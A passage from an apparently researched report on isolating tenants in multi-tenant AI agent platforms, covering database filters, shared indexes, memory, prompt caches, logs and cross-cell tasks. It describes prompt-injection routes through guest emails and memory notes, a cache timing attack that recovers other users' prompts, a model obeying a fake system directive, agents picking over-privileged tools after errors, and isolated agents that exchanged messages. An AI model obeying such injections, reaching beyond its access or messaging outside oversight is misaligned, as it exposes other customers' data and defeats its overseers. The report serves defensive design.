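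The researchers' module therefore applies the hotel condition to every table in a query. The Lyon receptionist would then presumably see some bookings without the guest's details, and the company would need to give each hotel its own copy of the guest's record.

#### What the filter costs

The filter can be slow when a user has several hotels. An index lets a database go straight to the rows it needs, but some ways of writing the filter's condition prevent this. Baig and colleagues timed several versions of the condition on their largest indexed table for a user with three hotels. The query returned the same result with each version.

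| How the query finds the user's hotels | Median time | Can the database enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A function checks whether each row's hotel is on the list | 5,781 ms | Yes |
| The database turns the list into a small table and looks up each hotel | 101 ms | Yes |
| The application writes the three hotels into the query | 81 ms | No |

The function is 57 times slower than the small table because the database has to scan the whole index to apply it. The faster version helps only if the table has an index on the hotel column, which about a fifth of the tables lacked.

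The module in the live system took a median of 452 ms, compared with 65 ms for a plain condition on three hotels. Most of the difference, 346 of 387 ms, came from a second condition that hides deleted records rather than from separation. The researchers think an index covering both conditions would remove most of the delay, but they could not test this because they were working on a read-only copy of the database.

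The delay also depended on the number of hotels. With the module, the time rose from about 1 second to 10 between 10 and 15 hotels, when the database switched to a different way of running the query. With the views, 20 hotels took 1.5 seconds. A single hotel, the case that matters for a strictly confined instance, took 1.4 seconds with the module and 0.2 with the views. The safer design was also faster in this system, though a database with better indexes might show little difference.

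Programs normally keep database connections open and reuse them. If the list of hotels from a Lyon request stays attached to a connection, a request from Nice may reuse that connection and read Lyon's records, even though the query is correct and the log looks normal. The researchers prevented this by opening a new connection for every request, which added 638 ms over their network. They now think the company should reconsider resetting the list each time a connection is reused, but they haven't built that.

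#### Rows without a hotel

In one busy table, more than three quarters of the rows had no hotel recorded. The filter hides such rows from everyone, which is safe, but an agent that adds up a hotel's transactions could report a total that is far too small, with no sign of an error. A company that introduces a filter on old data has to fill in the missing labels first.

### Testing the boundary

A filter fails closed if it returns nothing when information is missing or malformed. A careless filter might instead drop the condition and return everything. Baig and colleagues tested their filter with an empty list of hotels, text that was not a list, and a list containing one valid hotel and some junk. All three returned no rows. For a user with no hotels, the module adds the condition 1 = 0, which is never true. They also tried to widen a query with conditions such as "1 = 1 or hotel = Nice",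 and in all four attempts the query returned only the permitted hotel.

Two more tests concerned the views. A query that named a table directly got an error, and a connection with no list of hotels returned no rows. The researchers ran both tests on a local copy with the same structure as the live database, so they have not shown that the views work in production.

They also report two weaknesses in their own tests. An early version recorded a pass whatever the query returned. The list with one valid hotel would have returned no rows even if the filter had accepted that hotel, because the hotel had no records in the table. Since a system that always returned nothing would pass every test of this kind, the researchers also checked that users could read the records they were entitled to.

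Settings need tests as well. The module relies on a handwritten list that states, for each table, which column identifies the hotel and whether the table keeps deleted records. When the researchers compared the list with the real database, they found three mistakes, one of which had caused deleted records to be returned. They now run that comparison with every test.

### The document index

Agents often look up answers in documents such as policies and contracts. Software splits them into short passages, turns each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and stores the numbers in an index. A search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. If Lyon's agent asks about group discounts and the closest passage is in Nice's contract, a shared index with no filter will return that passage.

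Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, propose a design with three layers. The first labels each document with its owner when adding it to the index. The second checks permissions at search time, first for the index as a whole and then for each passage. The third is a model that all customers share and that receives only the permitted text. The server runs the agent's steps, because a customer could modify its own software to skip the permission check.

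The test used three invented departments with 100 documents each. Users made 300 searches for another department's documents. Without the permission check, 98–100% of the searches returned at least one forbidden passage, and with it none did. The test also included 90 injected prompts, which retrieved forbidden passages in 62–80% of cases without the check and in none with it.

The first figure isn't surprising, since the searches targeted exactly the documents that were unprotected. The zeros show that the software applied its rule correctly in a small test where every label was right. That is useful, but it is little indication of how the software would perform at a real company with years of mislabelled files. The test did not cover side channels such as timing and caches.

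The performance results are more useful to a company. The check added about 19 ms to a search, mostly to contact the login server, while the model took seconds to answer. Running the agent's steps on the server slowed the system more, adding about 3 seconds per request and roughly halving the number of requests it could handle at busy times.

The timing of the filter also matters. Some indexes search only the permitted passages. Others find the closest passages among everyone's documents and then discard the forbidden ones, which is just as secure but may leave no passages. Arceo and Narsing had such an index fetch five times as many passages as it needed before discarding any. With 100 passages in the index, the agent got all the passages it should have. With 1,000 it got 10% of them, and with 50,000 only 0.2%, so a test with a few documents would not reveal the problem. With this kind of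 index, an agent for a small hotel could tell a guest that the hotel has no policy on pets, because other hotels' policies had filled the search results.

In AWS's healthcare sample, clinics in the same tier share an index, and the agent's search tool filters each search by clinic. Patient records are also protected by a credential that works for only one clinic, but AWS describes no such limit for searches. If a programmer forgot the filter in a new search tool, it would expose the documents of every clinic in the tier. Separate indexes would prevent this, and AWS recommends them for regulated industries.

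### Separate stores and deletion

In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement close to a full silo. Each department of a company had its own model and its own document index with a separate password. They report that no prompt drew out another department's data, as expected, since the models had no access to it.

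Attacks on the surrounding systems were more successful. The researchers got into the indexes with guessed or leaked passwords in 2 of 35 attempts, and 2 of 20 entries in the shared logs exposed data across departments. They combine these results into a defence success rate of 92%, but that figure depends mainly on how good the passwords were and what the logs recorded. The test does show that the separation between databases depends on their passwords, and that a shared log can undo some of it.

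The paper also proposes deleting a conversation as soon as it ends. In 30 tests on the user's computer, files remained three times because the program crashed before it finished deleting them. In another 30 tests, data remained on the server four times, after network failures, a crash and a locked file. The deletion request was sent only once, with no retry if it got lost. The overall success rate of 76.75% averages these results with two others, one of which concerns screenshots, and it doesn't estimate the chance of a leak between tenants.

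The researchers tested their own desktop application rather than agents that use tools, so the rates would not carry over to an agent platform. The weakness probably would, because a program that deletes files one at a time can stop halfway. Destroying a whole microVM avoids this problem for everything inside it, but not for memory, caches and logs kept elsewhere.

### Long-term memory

AWS tells customers to store lasting information in AgentCore Memory rather than rely on a session to keep it. For example, an agent might save a note there that a guest prefers a quiet room, and a later session would include the note in its context.

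A note can also carry an instruction. Suppose a guest writes to the Lyon hotel asking the agent to copy all future booking confirmations to a certain address. If the agent saves this as a preference, every later session that loads the note will read the attacker's text, even though AWS has destroyed the microVM in which the agent first read it. If Lyon and Nice share their memory, the instruction also reaches Nice, without any request passing between the hotels.

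AWS proposes five levels of memory. Three cover a single tenant, a user within the tenant and one session. The other two hold knowledge that all tenants share and patterns that one type of agent has learned, and both cross tenant boundaries by design. It would be safest if agent instances could read these two levels but not write to them, and if a person reviewed each addition, although the agents would learn from one another more slowly.

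In the healthcare sample, each user's notes have a name that combines the tier, the clinic and the user. The agent gets a credential that lasts 15 minutes and opens only that user's notes. AWS's rule for issuing the credential requires the request to name a tier, a clinic and a user, but doesn't check that they are the right ones. As with session policies, an attacker who could run commands in the microVM might therefore request a credential for another clinic's notes, unless a separate program made the requests and read the clinic from the signed token.

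A rule that opens all notes whose names begin with "hotel-1" also opens those of hotel-12. Ending each hotel's part of the name with a separator and including that separator in the rule prevents this.

A company can instead give each tenant its own memory store, which AWS describes as safer but more expensive to operate. Neither arrangement protects Lyon from an instruction planted in its own memory. Staff have to find and delete the instruction, which is easier if the store records which session wrote each entry.

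### Model caches

A language model turns a prompt into intermediate values before it writes anything. Servers often keep these values so that the model can skip that part when another prompt begins with the same text. The response to the second prompt then starts sooner, so its sender can infer that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

In *I Know What You Asked* (2025), Wu and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover another user's prompt from a server that shares a cache among users. The servers they studied first answer the requests with the longest cached beginning. The attacker sends several guesses at the next word of the prompt and sees which one the server answers first. Repeating this reveals the prompt piece by piece. The same year, in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu and colleagues measured response times at commercial providers and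 found that seven, including OpenAI, shared caches among all their customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic now state in their documentation that they do not share these caches between organisations, and Anthropic has narrowed its own to workspaces, subdivisions of a customer's account. A software company is a single organisation to the provider, so its tenants, the 200 hotels, may still share one cache. To separate them, the company can create a workspace for each hotel, if the provider allows enough workspaces, or begin each hotel's prompts with a secret value unique to that hotel. The server software vLLM has a setting for such a value.

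The attack is harder through an agent than through direct access to the model, because the attacker controls only part of the prompt and the agent's other work obscures the timing. Preventing it takes a modest amount of extra computation. If every prompt starts with the same long instructions, the server processes them once for each hotel instead of once for all of them.

Some companies also cache whole answers and reuse them for similar questions. If the cache doesn't distinguish between hotels, a manager in Nice who asks for tonight's occupancy may get Lyon's figure. Adding the hotel to the key the cache uses to look up answers solves the problem, but the company saves less because hotels can no longer reuse each other's answers to general questions.

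Giving each tenant its own model removes shared model caches but is rarely affordable. Zhang and colleagues put the hardware for one copy of a large model at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. With 200 tenants and three models, the company would need 600 copies instead of three. Arceo and Narsing consider sharing acceptable if only permitted text reaches the model. Their design doesn't protect anything the model learned in training, so a company that trained one model on all its hotels' records could expose those records despite every filter described so far.

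### Logs

Logs collect text from every layer, often including prompts, search results and tool responses. A support employee or agent with access to a shared log can therefore read records that the database would have blocked them from seeing. The company can keep a separate log for each cell, or leave the contents out and record only what happened. Either choice makes it harder to investigate a fault that affects several hotels.

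In AWS's healthcare sample, the log entries carry the tier and clinic, so staff can find one clinic's activity and work out what it costs. These labels are only as reliable as the software that attaches them. When agents in the hotel trials used a neighbouring session's file, the server recorded their requests under that session. As a result, one Claude trial appeared to have obeyed an injected instruction when another agent had made the request, and an investigator who trusted the label would have shut down the wrong instance. Baig and colleagues noticed the error because the times didn't match.

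## What the cells still have in common

Even if a company gives each hotel its own credentials, database, memory and logs, some parts still serve all the hotels. Shared services send each request to the right cell, check who sent it and store the tokens for outside services. The same engineers release new versions everywhere, and every agent instance probably runs the same model. A fault in any of these can affect every cell, so it counts towards the share c in the formula for average harm, and adding cells does not reduce that share.

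### The cell router

AWS calls the cell router a single point of failure, because it is the only component that holds the shared state of all the cells. If the router stops, every hotel loses service. It may also send Lyon's requests to Nice's cell by mistake. A cell that trusts the router would then handle them with Nice's credentials. If the cell instead reads the hotel from the signed login token and refuses hotels it does not serve, Lyon's requests fail and Lyon has an outage.

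Besides keeping the router thin, AWS recommends building it as several independent copies. In one of its designs, the control plane writes the list of customers and their cells to a file, and each copy of the router keeps the list in memory, so the router keeps working if the control plane or the file storage fails. However, an error in the list can spread to every copy. A company can reduce this risk by giving a new list to one copy first and by having the router reject any list that moves more than a few customers at once.

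### The identity service

Most of the checks described so far start from a login token, so they depend on the service that issues the token and the software that verifies it. Microsoft's business customers manage their accounts and logins with Entra ID, in which each organisation is a tenant. *One Token to rule them all* (dirkjanm, 2025) describes a flaw that could have given an attacker full control of almost any tenant.

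Microsoft's own services used "Actor tokens" to act for a user when they called one another. The email service, Exchange, would get a signed Actor token, wrap it in an unsigned token that named the user, and send both to another service. Because the outer token was unsigned, anyone with an Actor token could name any user. This should have worked only within one tenant, but the Azure AD Graph API, an older service for reading and changing account data, accepted the pair even if the two tokens named different tenants. A researcher got an Actor token in one test tenant, put another test tenant's ID in the outer token, and received the second tenant's data. An attacker could have named an administrator of another tenant and taken over that tenant.

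Customers could not have prevented this with stricter settings, because Actor tokens bypassed the login rules that customers set. The tokens lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them. The researcher reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. It became public in September, with the maximum severity score of 10 in the public catalogue of software flaws (MITRE, *CVE-2025-55241*, 2025). Microsoft found no sign in its own records that anyone had used the flaw. Customers can't confirm this, because an attacker who only read their data would have left no trace in their logs.

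The researcher thinks the attack would probably not have crossed from the ordinary cloud into Microsoft's separate national clouds, because those sign tokens with their own keys. A company can likewise give each group of cells its own signing key. Lyon's cell would then reject a token from another group even if a programmer forgot to make it compare the hotels' names. A restriction that does not depend on the login, such as a network that only Lyon's instances can enter, also helps.

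Separate systems can also share a secret without their owners knowing. ServiceNow, whose IT support software many companies use, gives each customer its own instance. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents* quotes a researcher who found that some integrations came with the same secret in every instance. With that secret and an employee's email address, an attacker could impersonate the employee. The security company AppOmni says the attacker could impersonate an administrator and use an AI agent to create new accounts with full privileges. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports in *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) that in October 2025 ServiceNow updated the instances it hosts. A company can avoid this fault by generating new secrets for each cell and checking that no two cells share one.

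### The token store

An agent that works with outside services needs a token for each customer's account on those services, and the company that runs the agent often keeps all the tokens together. Salesloft, which sells sales software, held these tokens for customers of Drift, its AI chat agent. Many had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records about their own clients. In August 2025, human attackers used stolen tokens to copy those records.

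The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*. They later entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into either system. According to SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), which fills gaps in the public account with informed speculation, they moved from GitHub to AWS using access keys stored in the code.

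*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google report, describes how the attackers exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems from 8 to 18 August and searched it for passwords and keys to other services. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google announced that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

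Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected by the breach. The true number of victims is probably between the two, since companies do not always announce a breach.

Each customer had its own token, which limited how much that customer lost. In Google Workspace, for example, the attackers could open only the email accounts that a customer had connected to Drift. But separate tokens did not limit the number of customers affected, because one vendor held all the tokens.

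Separate encryption keys might have helped, depending on how the attackers obtained the tokens. If Salesloft had encrypted each customer's token with a different key, a thief who copied only the stored tokens could not have used them. But Drift had to decrypt a token whenever it contacted a customer's Salesforce system, so an attacker who controlled Drift's software could have made it decrypt them all. Separate keys limit such an attacker only if the software also runs in separate cells, each able to use only its own customers' keys. A key management service can also cap decryptions and raise an alarm if someone requests hundreds within minutes.

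Each customer could instead have kept its own token and run a small gateway that added the token to Drift's requests. The attackers would then have found no Salesforce tokens at Drift. They could still have sent requests through the gateways while they controlled Drift, but a gateway that offered only the operations a chat agent needs could have refused to export thousands of records. Each customer could also have closed its gateway without waiting for Salesloft. But hundreds of customers would have had to run and protect a gateway, and some would surely have done it badly.

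A simpler measure protected Okta, which sells login software and used Drift. Okta had set Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from certain internet addresses, so the attackers failed when they tried the token from elsewhere. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this the single most important control in preventing a breach. CyberScoop explains that many companies do not set such limits because the work is manual and needs every vendor's cooperation. The limit would not have stopped the attackers if they had sent their requests from Drift's own servers.

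Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) also recommends tying a token to the program that received it. The program must prove it holds a private key, so a stolen token is useless unless the thief also takes the key, which can happen if the two are stored together. Okta describes a similar theft in October 2025 from Gainsight, another vendor whose software connects to Salesforce, and says it exposed the tokens of more than 200 organisations.

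### The control plane and the release process

AWS says control planes are more likely to fail than the parts of a system that handle requests, so it wants cells to keep running on the last settings they received. This prevents outages, but a cell running on old settings also accepts old permissions. If staff withdraw the Lyon agent's access while the control plane is down, Lyon's cell may not receive the change. Credentials that expire after an hour limit the delay, but if the service that issues them fails, no cell can work for much more than an hour.

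An attacker or agent with the control plane's permissions could also delete every cell. A company can divide those permissions among several roles. The role that sets up a new hotel's cell, for example, doesn't need permission to delete existing cells or read their data.

A fault in new software can also reach every cell. AWS's *Cell deployment* advises releasing software cell by cell, but this helps only if the fault appears while few cells have the new version.

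An outage at Google shows how a fault can stay hidden during a gradual release. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, which checks policies and quotas for requests to its services. Google released the new code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because it needed a certain kind of policy change to trigger it (Congdon, 2025, *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, citing Google's incident report). On 12 June, someone made a policy change that contained blank fields. Google's database copied the change worldwide within seconds (Google's report, quoted in Willison, 2025), and the copies of Service Control in each region crashed when they read the blank fields. Google Cloud and Google Workspace were among the products that returned errors, according to the report, which the Google customer Ventrata republished.

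Google released the code gradually but the policy data all at once, and the two together caused the crash. A company with cells needs to release settings gradually, as it does code. For agents, these settings include permission rules, tool descriptions and the standing instructions in the prompt. Urgent changes, such as blocking an attacker, may have to go everywhere at once, so they need a format that software can check for blank or impossible values before release.

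### The model and its prompt

A language model is a large file of numbers that normally stays the same from one request to the next. Given the same text, every copy computes essentially the same probabilities for the next piece of text. The server usually chooses among the likely pieces at random, so two copies may answer differently, but they are equally likely to make a mistake.

Suppose a model always fails on 1 in 100 inputs and never on the rest. An instance in Lyon and another in Nice each fail on 1% of inputs. If they failed independently, an input sent to both would make both fail 1 time in 10,000. Because they run the same model, they fail on the same inputs, so both fail 1 time in 100.

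A shared weakness can make many cells fail together when they receive the same text, such as a document a supplier sends to every hotel or an email an attacker sends to them all. The attacker can also buy access to the same model and use it to refine the email before sending it. On most days the two hotels receive different inputs, so their shared weakness does not make them fail together.

#### Different models in different cells

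Running a different model in some cells helps only partly, because models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together.

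*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that some of this agreement may come from the questions, since most models get hard questions wrong whether or not the models have anything in common. This matters to anyone studying why models are alike, but less to the hotel company, whose cells fail together on a hard request either way.

Neither study tested attacks, where models can differ more. In the hotel trials, Gemini obeyed a fake system directive that the newer OpenAI models refused. A company that ran Gemini in half its cells and a newer OpenAI model in the rest would have limited that attack to the Gemini cells. But it would have been exposed to attacks that work on either model, and its engineers would have to test every prompt on both models.

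#### Releasing a model or prompt cell by cell

A gradual release reveals frequent faults sooner than rare ones. A company with 20 equal cells and 10,000 requests a day handles 500 a day in each cell. The table shows the average wait for the first failure.

| Share of requests that fail | New version in one cell | New version in all 20 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 hours | 14 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 days | 1 day |
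| 1 in 100,000 | 200 days | 10 days |

If the company tries the new version in one cell for a week, it will almost certainly see the most common of these faults and will probably miss the other two. The table is also based on the assumption that staff recognise a failure when it happens, but a small drop in quality is harder to notice. If an agent's success rate fell from 90% to 87%, staff would have to judge about 1,800 requests from the new version and as many from the old to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance level. One cell would take almost four days to supply that many.

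Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes faults of both kinds in its coding agent in spring 2026. Anthropic added a line to the agent's standing instructions limiting the length of its replies. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, but after the release a broader set of tests found a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the line after four days.

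Another change had a bug that affected only sessions idle for more than an hour. The agent then kept losing its earlier reasoning and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic fixed it 15 days after release. Users' complaints were hard to tell from normal variation at first, partly because Anthropic had released three changes to different groups of users at different times. It now plans more gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release.

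Waiting longer helps with rare faults but not with dormant ones, which need a trigger that may not occur during the wait. For example, a week of ordinary guests' emails won't reveal a model's weakness to a certain injected instruction if nobody has written that instruction yet. Testers can send known kinds of attack to the first cell. The company can also keep a few cells on the previous model for months, which protects them from any weakness that only the new model has but leaves them with the old model's known weaknesses.

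When a dormant fault appears, the company needs to be able to return every cell to the previous version quickly. This is easier if engineers release changes to the model and the prompt separately, so that they know which one to undo.

### Staff with wide access

Support staff, engineers and outside consultants often have accounts that work in every cell. An attacker who steals such an account can reach all the cells, and so can an agent that an engineer runs with their own credentials. An orchestrating agent, which assigns work to instances in several cells, can have equally wide access.

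Such people can also link organisations that are otherwise separate. When an organisation that uses Entra invites an outside consultant as a guest, its records include an ID number from the consultant's own employer. The researcher who found the Entra flaw explains that an attacker could have read that number, used it to impersonate the consultant at the employer, found more guests there, and continued from tenant to tenant. Microsoft's own tenant would probably have been among the first compromised, because Microsoft's consultants are often guests in its customers' tenants. The researcher says the guest accounts are not a risk by themselves, but would have let an attack spread much faster.

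A company can give staff no standing access to the cells and have them request access to one cell for a few hours, with a colleague's approval. Their agents should then receive credentials only for that cell. This slows repairs most when a fault affects every cell, because engineers need access to all of them. Many companies keep an emergency account for this purpose. Agents should not be able to use it, and any use should trigger an alarm.

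### Communication between cells

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, which evaluates AI models, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages. If instances in different cells can do this, an instruction planted in the Nice cell can reach the Lyon cell, as it could through a shared memory. A company therefore has to check which shared components its agents can write to as well as which records they can read.

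## Tasks that need access to several cells

Some tasks involve more than one cell. When engineers find a flaw in the booking software, they have to patch it in every cell. An investigator tracing an attack on the Lyon hotel needs to know whether the attacker also got into the Nice hotel's cell. Moving a customer to a new cell means reading from one cell and writing to another. Someone who owns hotels in Lyon, Nice and Lille will want to compare them. If the Nice hotel's agent finds a good way to handle late arrivals, other hotels could use it too.

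AWS's rule that requests spanning cells should be a minority and go back through the cell router also applies to agents. Each cell can then apply its usual checks to every request and needs no credentials for other cells. The router has to stay thin, so another component has to send the question to several cells and combine the answers, a pattern called scatter-gather. That component may be an agent or an ordinary program, and the danger of the task depends largely on what the component can read and change.

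### How a few wide tasks raise the exposure

The company with 200 customers in 20 cells can keep most agent instances to 10 customers. Suppose 95% of its tasks need one cell and 5% need all 20, and that an instance doing one of these wide tasks gets a credential for every cell. The average reach is then:

0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 10 = 19.5 customers

The average of 19.5 customers per task is nearly twice the reach of an ordinary task, and wide tasks account for 10 of the 19.5, or just over half. With N customers, k cells and a share w of wide tasks, the average is wN + (1 − w)N/k. Wide tasks account for more than half of it once w exceeds 1/(k + 1), which is 4.8% for 20 cells. Doubling the number of cells to 40 would lower the average to 14.75 customers, and so would halving the share of wide tasks to 2.5%.

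Average reach understates the danger of prompt injection, because an instance that reads text from 20 cells is also more likely to come across a planted instruction. Suppose the text an instance reads from each cell has a small chance p of containing an instruction that works. An ordinary task, which reads from one cell, exposes 10 customers with probability p, or 10p customers on average. A task that reads from 20 cells exposes 200 customers with probability of about 20p, or about 4,000p customers on average.

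If a separate instance handles each cell instead, each one reads only its own cell's text and can expose only that cell's 10 customers. The wide task then exposes 20 × 10p = 200p customers on average. The table shows the totals for a million tasks when p is one in a million.

| Arrangement | Customers exposed per million tasks |
|---|---|
| No division, so every instance reaches all 200 customers | 390 |
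| 20 cells, with one credential for all of them in wide tasks | 210 |
| 20 cells, with a separate instance for each cell in wide tasks | 20 |

With the wide credential, dividing access reduces exposure by less than half, even though 95% of tasks stay within a single cell. The figure of 20 holds only if the separate instances can't pass instructions to one another, either directly or through a coordinating agent.

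### Five ways to compare three hotels

The owner of the hotels in Lyon, Nice and Lille asks why Lyon earned less per room in July than the other two, and what it should charge next summer. Each hotel is in its own cell. Lyon's booking records show that it cut its prices on 5 July, and guest emails show that noisy building work began next door on 3 July. A good answer needs both facts as well as the prices in Nice and Lille.

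| Method | Reach | Text that passes between cells | What the comparison loses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with a wide credential | All three hotels at once | Everything the agent reads | Nothing | One session |
| One agent visiting the cells in turn | One hotel at a time | Any notes carried to the next visit | The chance to look back at an earlier hotel | Three sessions, one after another |
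| One agent per cell, with code merging fixed-format results | One hotel per instance | None, only numbers and choices from a list | Anything the form has no field for | Three sessions, and a new form for each kind of question |
| An orchestrating agent that reads free text | One hotel per instance, but the orchestrator directs all three | Replies and new instructions | Details missing from the replies | At least four sessions and more text to process |
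| A read-only store of aggregated data | Totals for every hotel in the store, but no individual records | None | Causes, recent events and individual bookings | Regular exports from every cell, then cheap queries |

#### One agent with a wide credential

A single instance with access to all three hotels can read Lyon's emails beside its prices and notice that the price cut followed the building work by two days. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect better answers this way. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent would read, and M the messages that several agents would exchange instead. Since the agents compute M from C, the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that:

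I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I(Y; C) measures how much C reveals about the answer, Y. Messages can leave out some of that information but can't add to it. The inequality guarantees a better answer from C only if the reader makes perfect use of it. A real model may overlook the building site among thousands of emails, in which case a short summary could help.

An email from a Lyon guest can now steer an agent that can also open Nice's records. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with 500 attacks each in two set-ups. Injected text made agents misuse their privileges in 91% of attacks when the agents chose each step as they went, and in 79% when they planned the task first. The researchers crafted these attacks carefully, so ordinary hostile emails would probably succeed less often.

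Agents may also use the extra access when no attacker is involved. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most of them sometimes chose a more powerful tool than the task needed, and did so much more often after a tool had failed. An agent that gets an error when it queries Lyon's bookings might therefore try a tool that searches every hotel.

Staff may find it hard to reconstruct what happened from the log. Baig and colleagues say their system's log records which tables a query read but not the filter it used. A query for the wrong hotel therefore looks the same in the log as a correct one if the user has access to both hotels. Their system can also authorise a user for the whole estate without listing the hotels, so new hotels are presumably covered automatically.

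A wide credential is easier to justify for this comparison than for a patch. The owner is already allowed to see all three hotels, and the agent only needs to read prices, bookings and emails. A credential for patching all 20 cells has to allow changes, so an agent that went wrong could damage the records of 200 unrelated customers.

#### One agent visiting the cells in turn

Ordinary software can instead start a session with a credential for Lyon, save the agent's findings, end the session and start another for Nice. The agent then never holds credentials for two hotels at once.

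Each visit needs a new session as well as a new credential. In AWS's sample code, a temporary credential lasts an hour. If each visit took five minutes and the agent kept the same session, it could hold 12 working credentials by the end of the first hour. Lyon's emails would also still be in its context when it opened Nice's records.

Notes carried from one visit to the next can also take an injected instruction from Lyon to Nice and Lille, as notes in a shared memory can. The company could let the agent carry only numbers forward, or carry nothing and give the owner three separate reports to compare. The agent also can't look back at a city it has left, so if it learns in Lille that a festival filled the city's hotels in July, it needs another visit to Lyon to check for a similar event there.

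Patching suits this method well because work in one cell doesn't require information from another. Engineers write and test the patch once, outside the cells. An agent then installs it in one cell, runs the tests there and reports whether they passed, and ordinary software decides whether to continue. At 30 minutes per cell, patching 20 cells one after another takes ten hours, which is too slow if attackers are already using the flaw. Patching one cell and then the other 19 at once takes an hour and still gives engineers one chance to stop a faulty patch.

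Moving a customer from one cell to another requires access to both at once, but an ordinary program can do it. The program needs permission to read that customer's data in the old cell and write it in the new one. Begg and Kang recommend automating such moves and continually testing the process with test accounts. If an agent has to repair a record that the program couldn't copy, it can work in one cell at a time.

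#### One agent per cell, with code merging the results

In this arrangement, one instance works in each hotel and fills in a form with the average price, the occupancy and one of a few listed reasons for any change, such as an event, building work or a price error. An ordinary program checks that each price is a plausible number and each reason is on the list, then builds the comparison. Because the program contains no language model, an instruction in a guest's email can't steer it. The email could still make Lyon's instance enter false figures, which would spoil the comparison but wouldn't give that instance access to Nice's records.

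The main difficulty is deciding what to put on the form. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives the example of two agents that each know the type of one connector and must judge whether the two fit together. Each puts the probability at 50%. The answer can't be calculated from those two estimates, but it would be obvious if the agents reported the connector types. The owner's form should likewise collect prices and dates, not each hotel's opinion on whether its price is too low. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) suggests that agents also need to recognise how uncertain they are and interpret each other's uncertainty, so the form might need a field for uncertainty.

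Results from agents that combine their own data support leaving the merging to code. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data among 2 to 100 agents, which exchanged messages to solve 30 kinds of problem. The best of three models succeeded 37% of the time on average. Its success rate was 62% on problems such as finding the largest number, where the agents only had to combine partial results, but 12% on problems such as sorting, where any agent's data could affect every answer. On the simpler problems, the agents often had nearly all the information they needed but still failed to combine it.

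An ordinary program finds the largest of 20 numbers correctly every time. The benchmark's task is harder than the owner's comparison because every agent must reach the full answer, and the three models tested were openly available ones that are now well behind the best. Stronger models would probably fail less often, but there is little reason to use a model for sums and rankings.

The method also works for the early stages of tracing an attack. An investigator can run a query in every cell that returns only whether a certain internet address or stolen token appears in the logs, and when. The investigator then needs wider access only to the cells with a match.

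#### An orchestrating agent

An orchestrating agent can question the three instances and read their written replies. If the Lyon instance mentions the building site, the orchestrator can ask the Nice and Lille instances whether anything similar happened there. It can follow up on reasons that nobody included on a form, and it needs no credentials for any hotel's records.

A coordinator that questions several agents misses things that a single agent with all the facts would see. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on problems from law, finance, medicine and software. It identified the facts needed for each answer and either gave them all to one model or spread them among several agents, which a coordinator questioned. Spreading the facts lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points, and the rate fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had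 to find the facts in long documents themselves. Only some of that second loss comes from dividing the work, because a single agent would also have had to search the documents.

The researchers traced some of the losses in the finance problems to the coordinator's questions, which were sometimes so narrow that an agent with several useful facts gave only some of them. Lyon's instance might similarly leave out the building site if the orchestrator asked only about prices. In a set of tax problems, some agents had documents but none of the necessary facts. The final answer was right 21% of the time with their messages included and 69% of the time when the researchers removed them. An orchestrator should therefore question only the cells that are likely to hold relevant facts.

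Replies can be short, but too tight a limit lowers the success rate. On two sets of legal problems, GPT-5.5 succeeded 55% of the time when each message was limited to 32 tokens (roughly 25 words) and 79% of the time when the limit was 128 tokens. Raising the limit to 256 tokens brought no further gain.

These figures probably overstate the loss for most tasks, because Park and colleagues built the problems so that no agent could solve one alone. They also kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once when given all the facts, which favours the single model. Training the agents to cooperate clearly improved their results on financial problems, but training on ordinary contracts barely improved results on merger agreements.

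#### The return path

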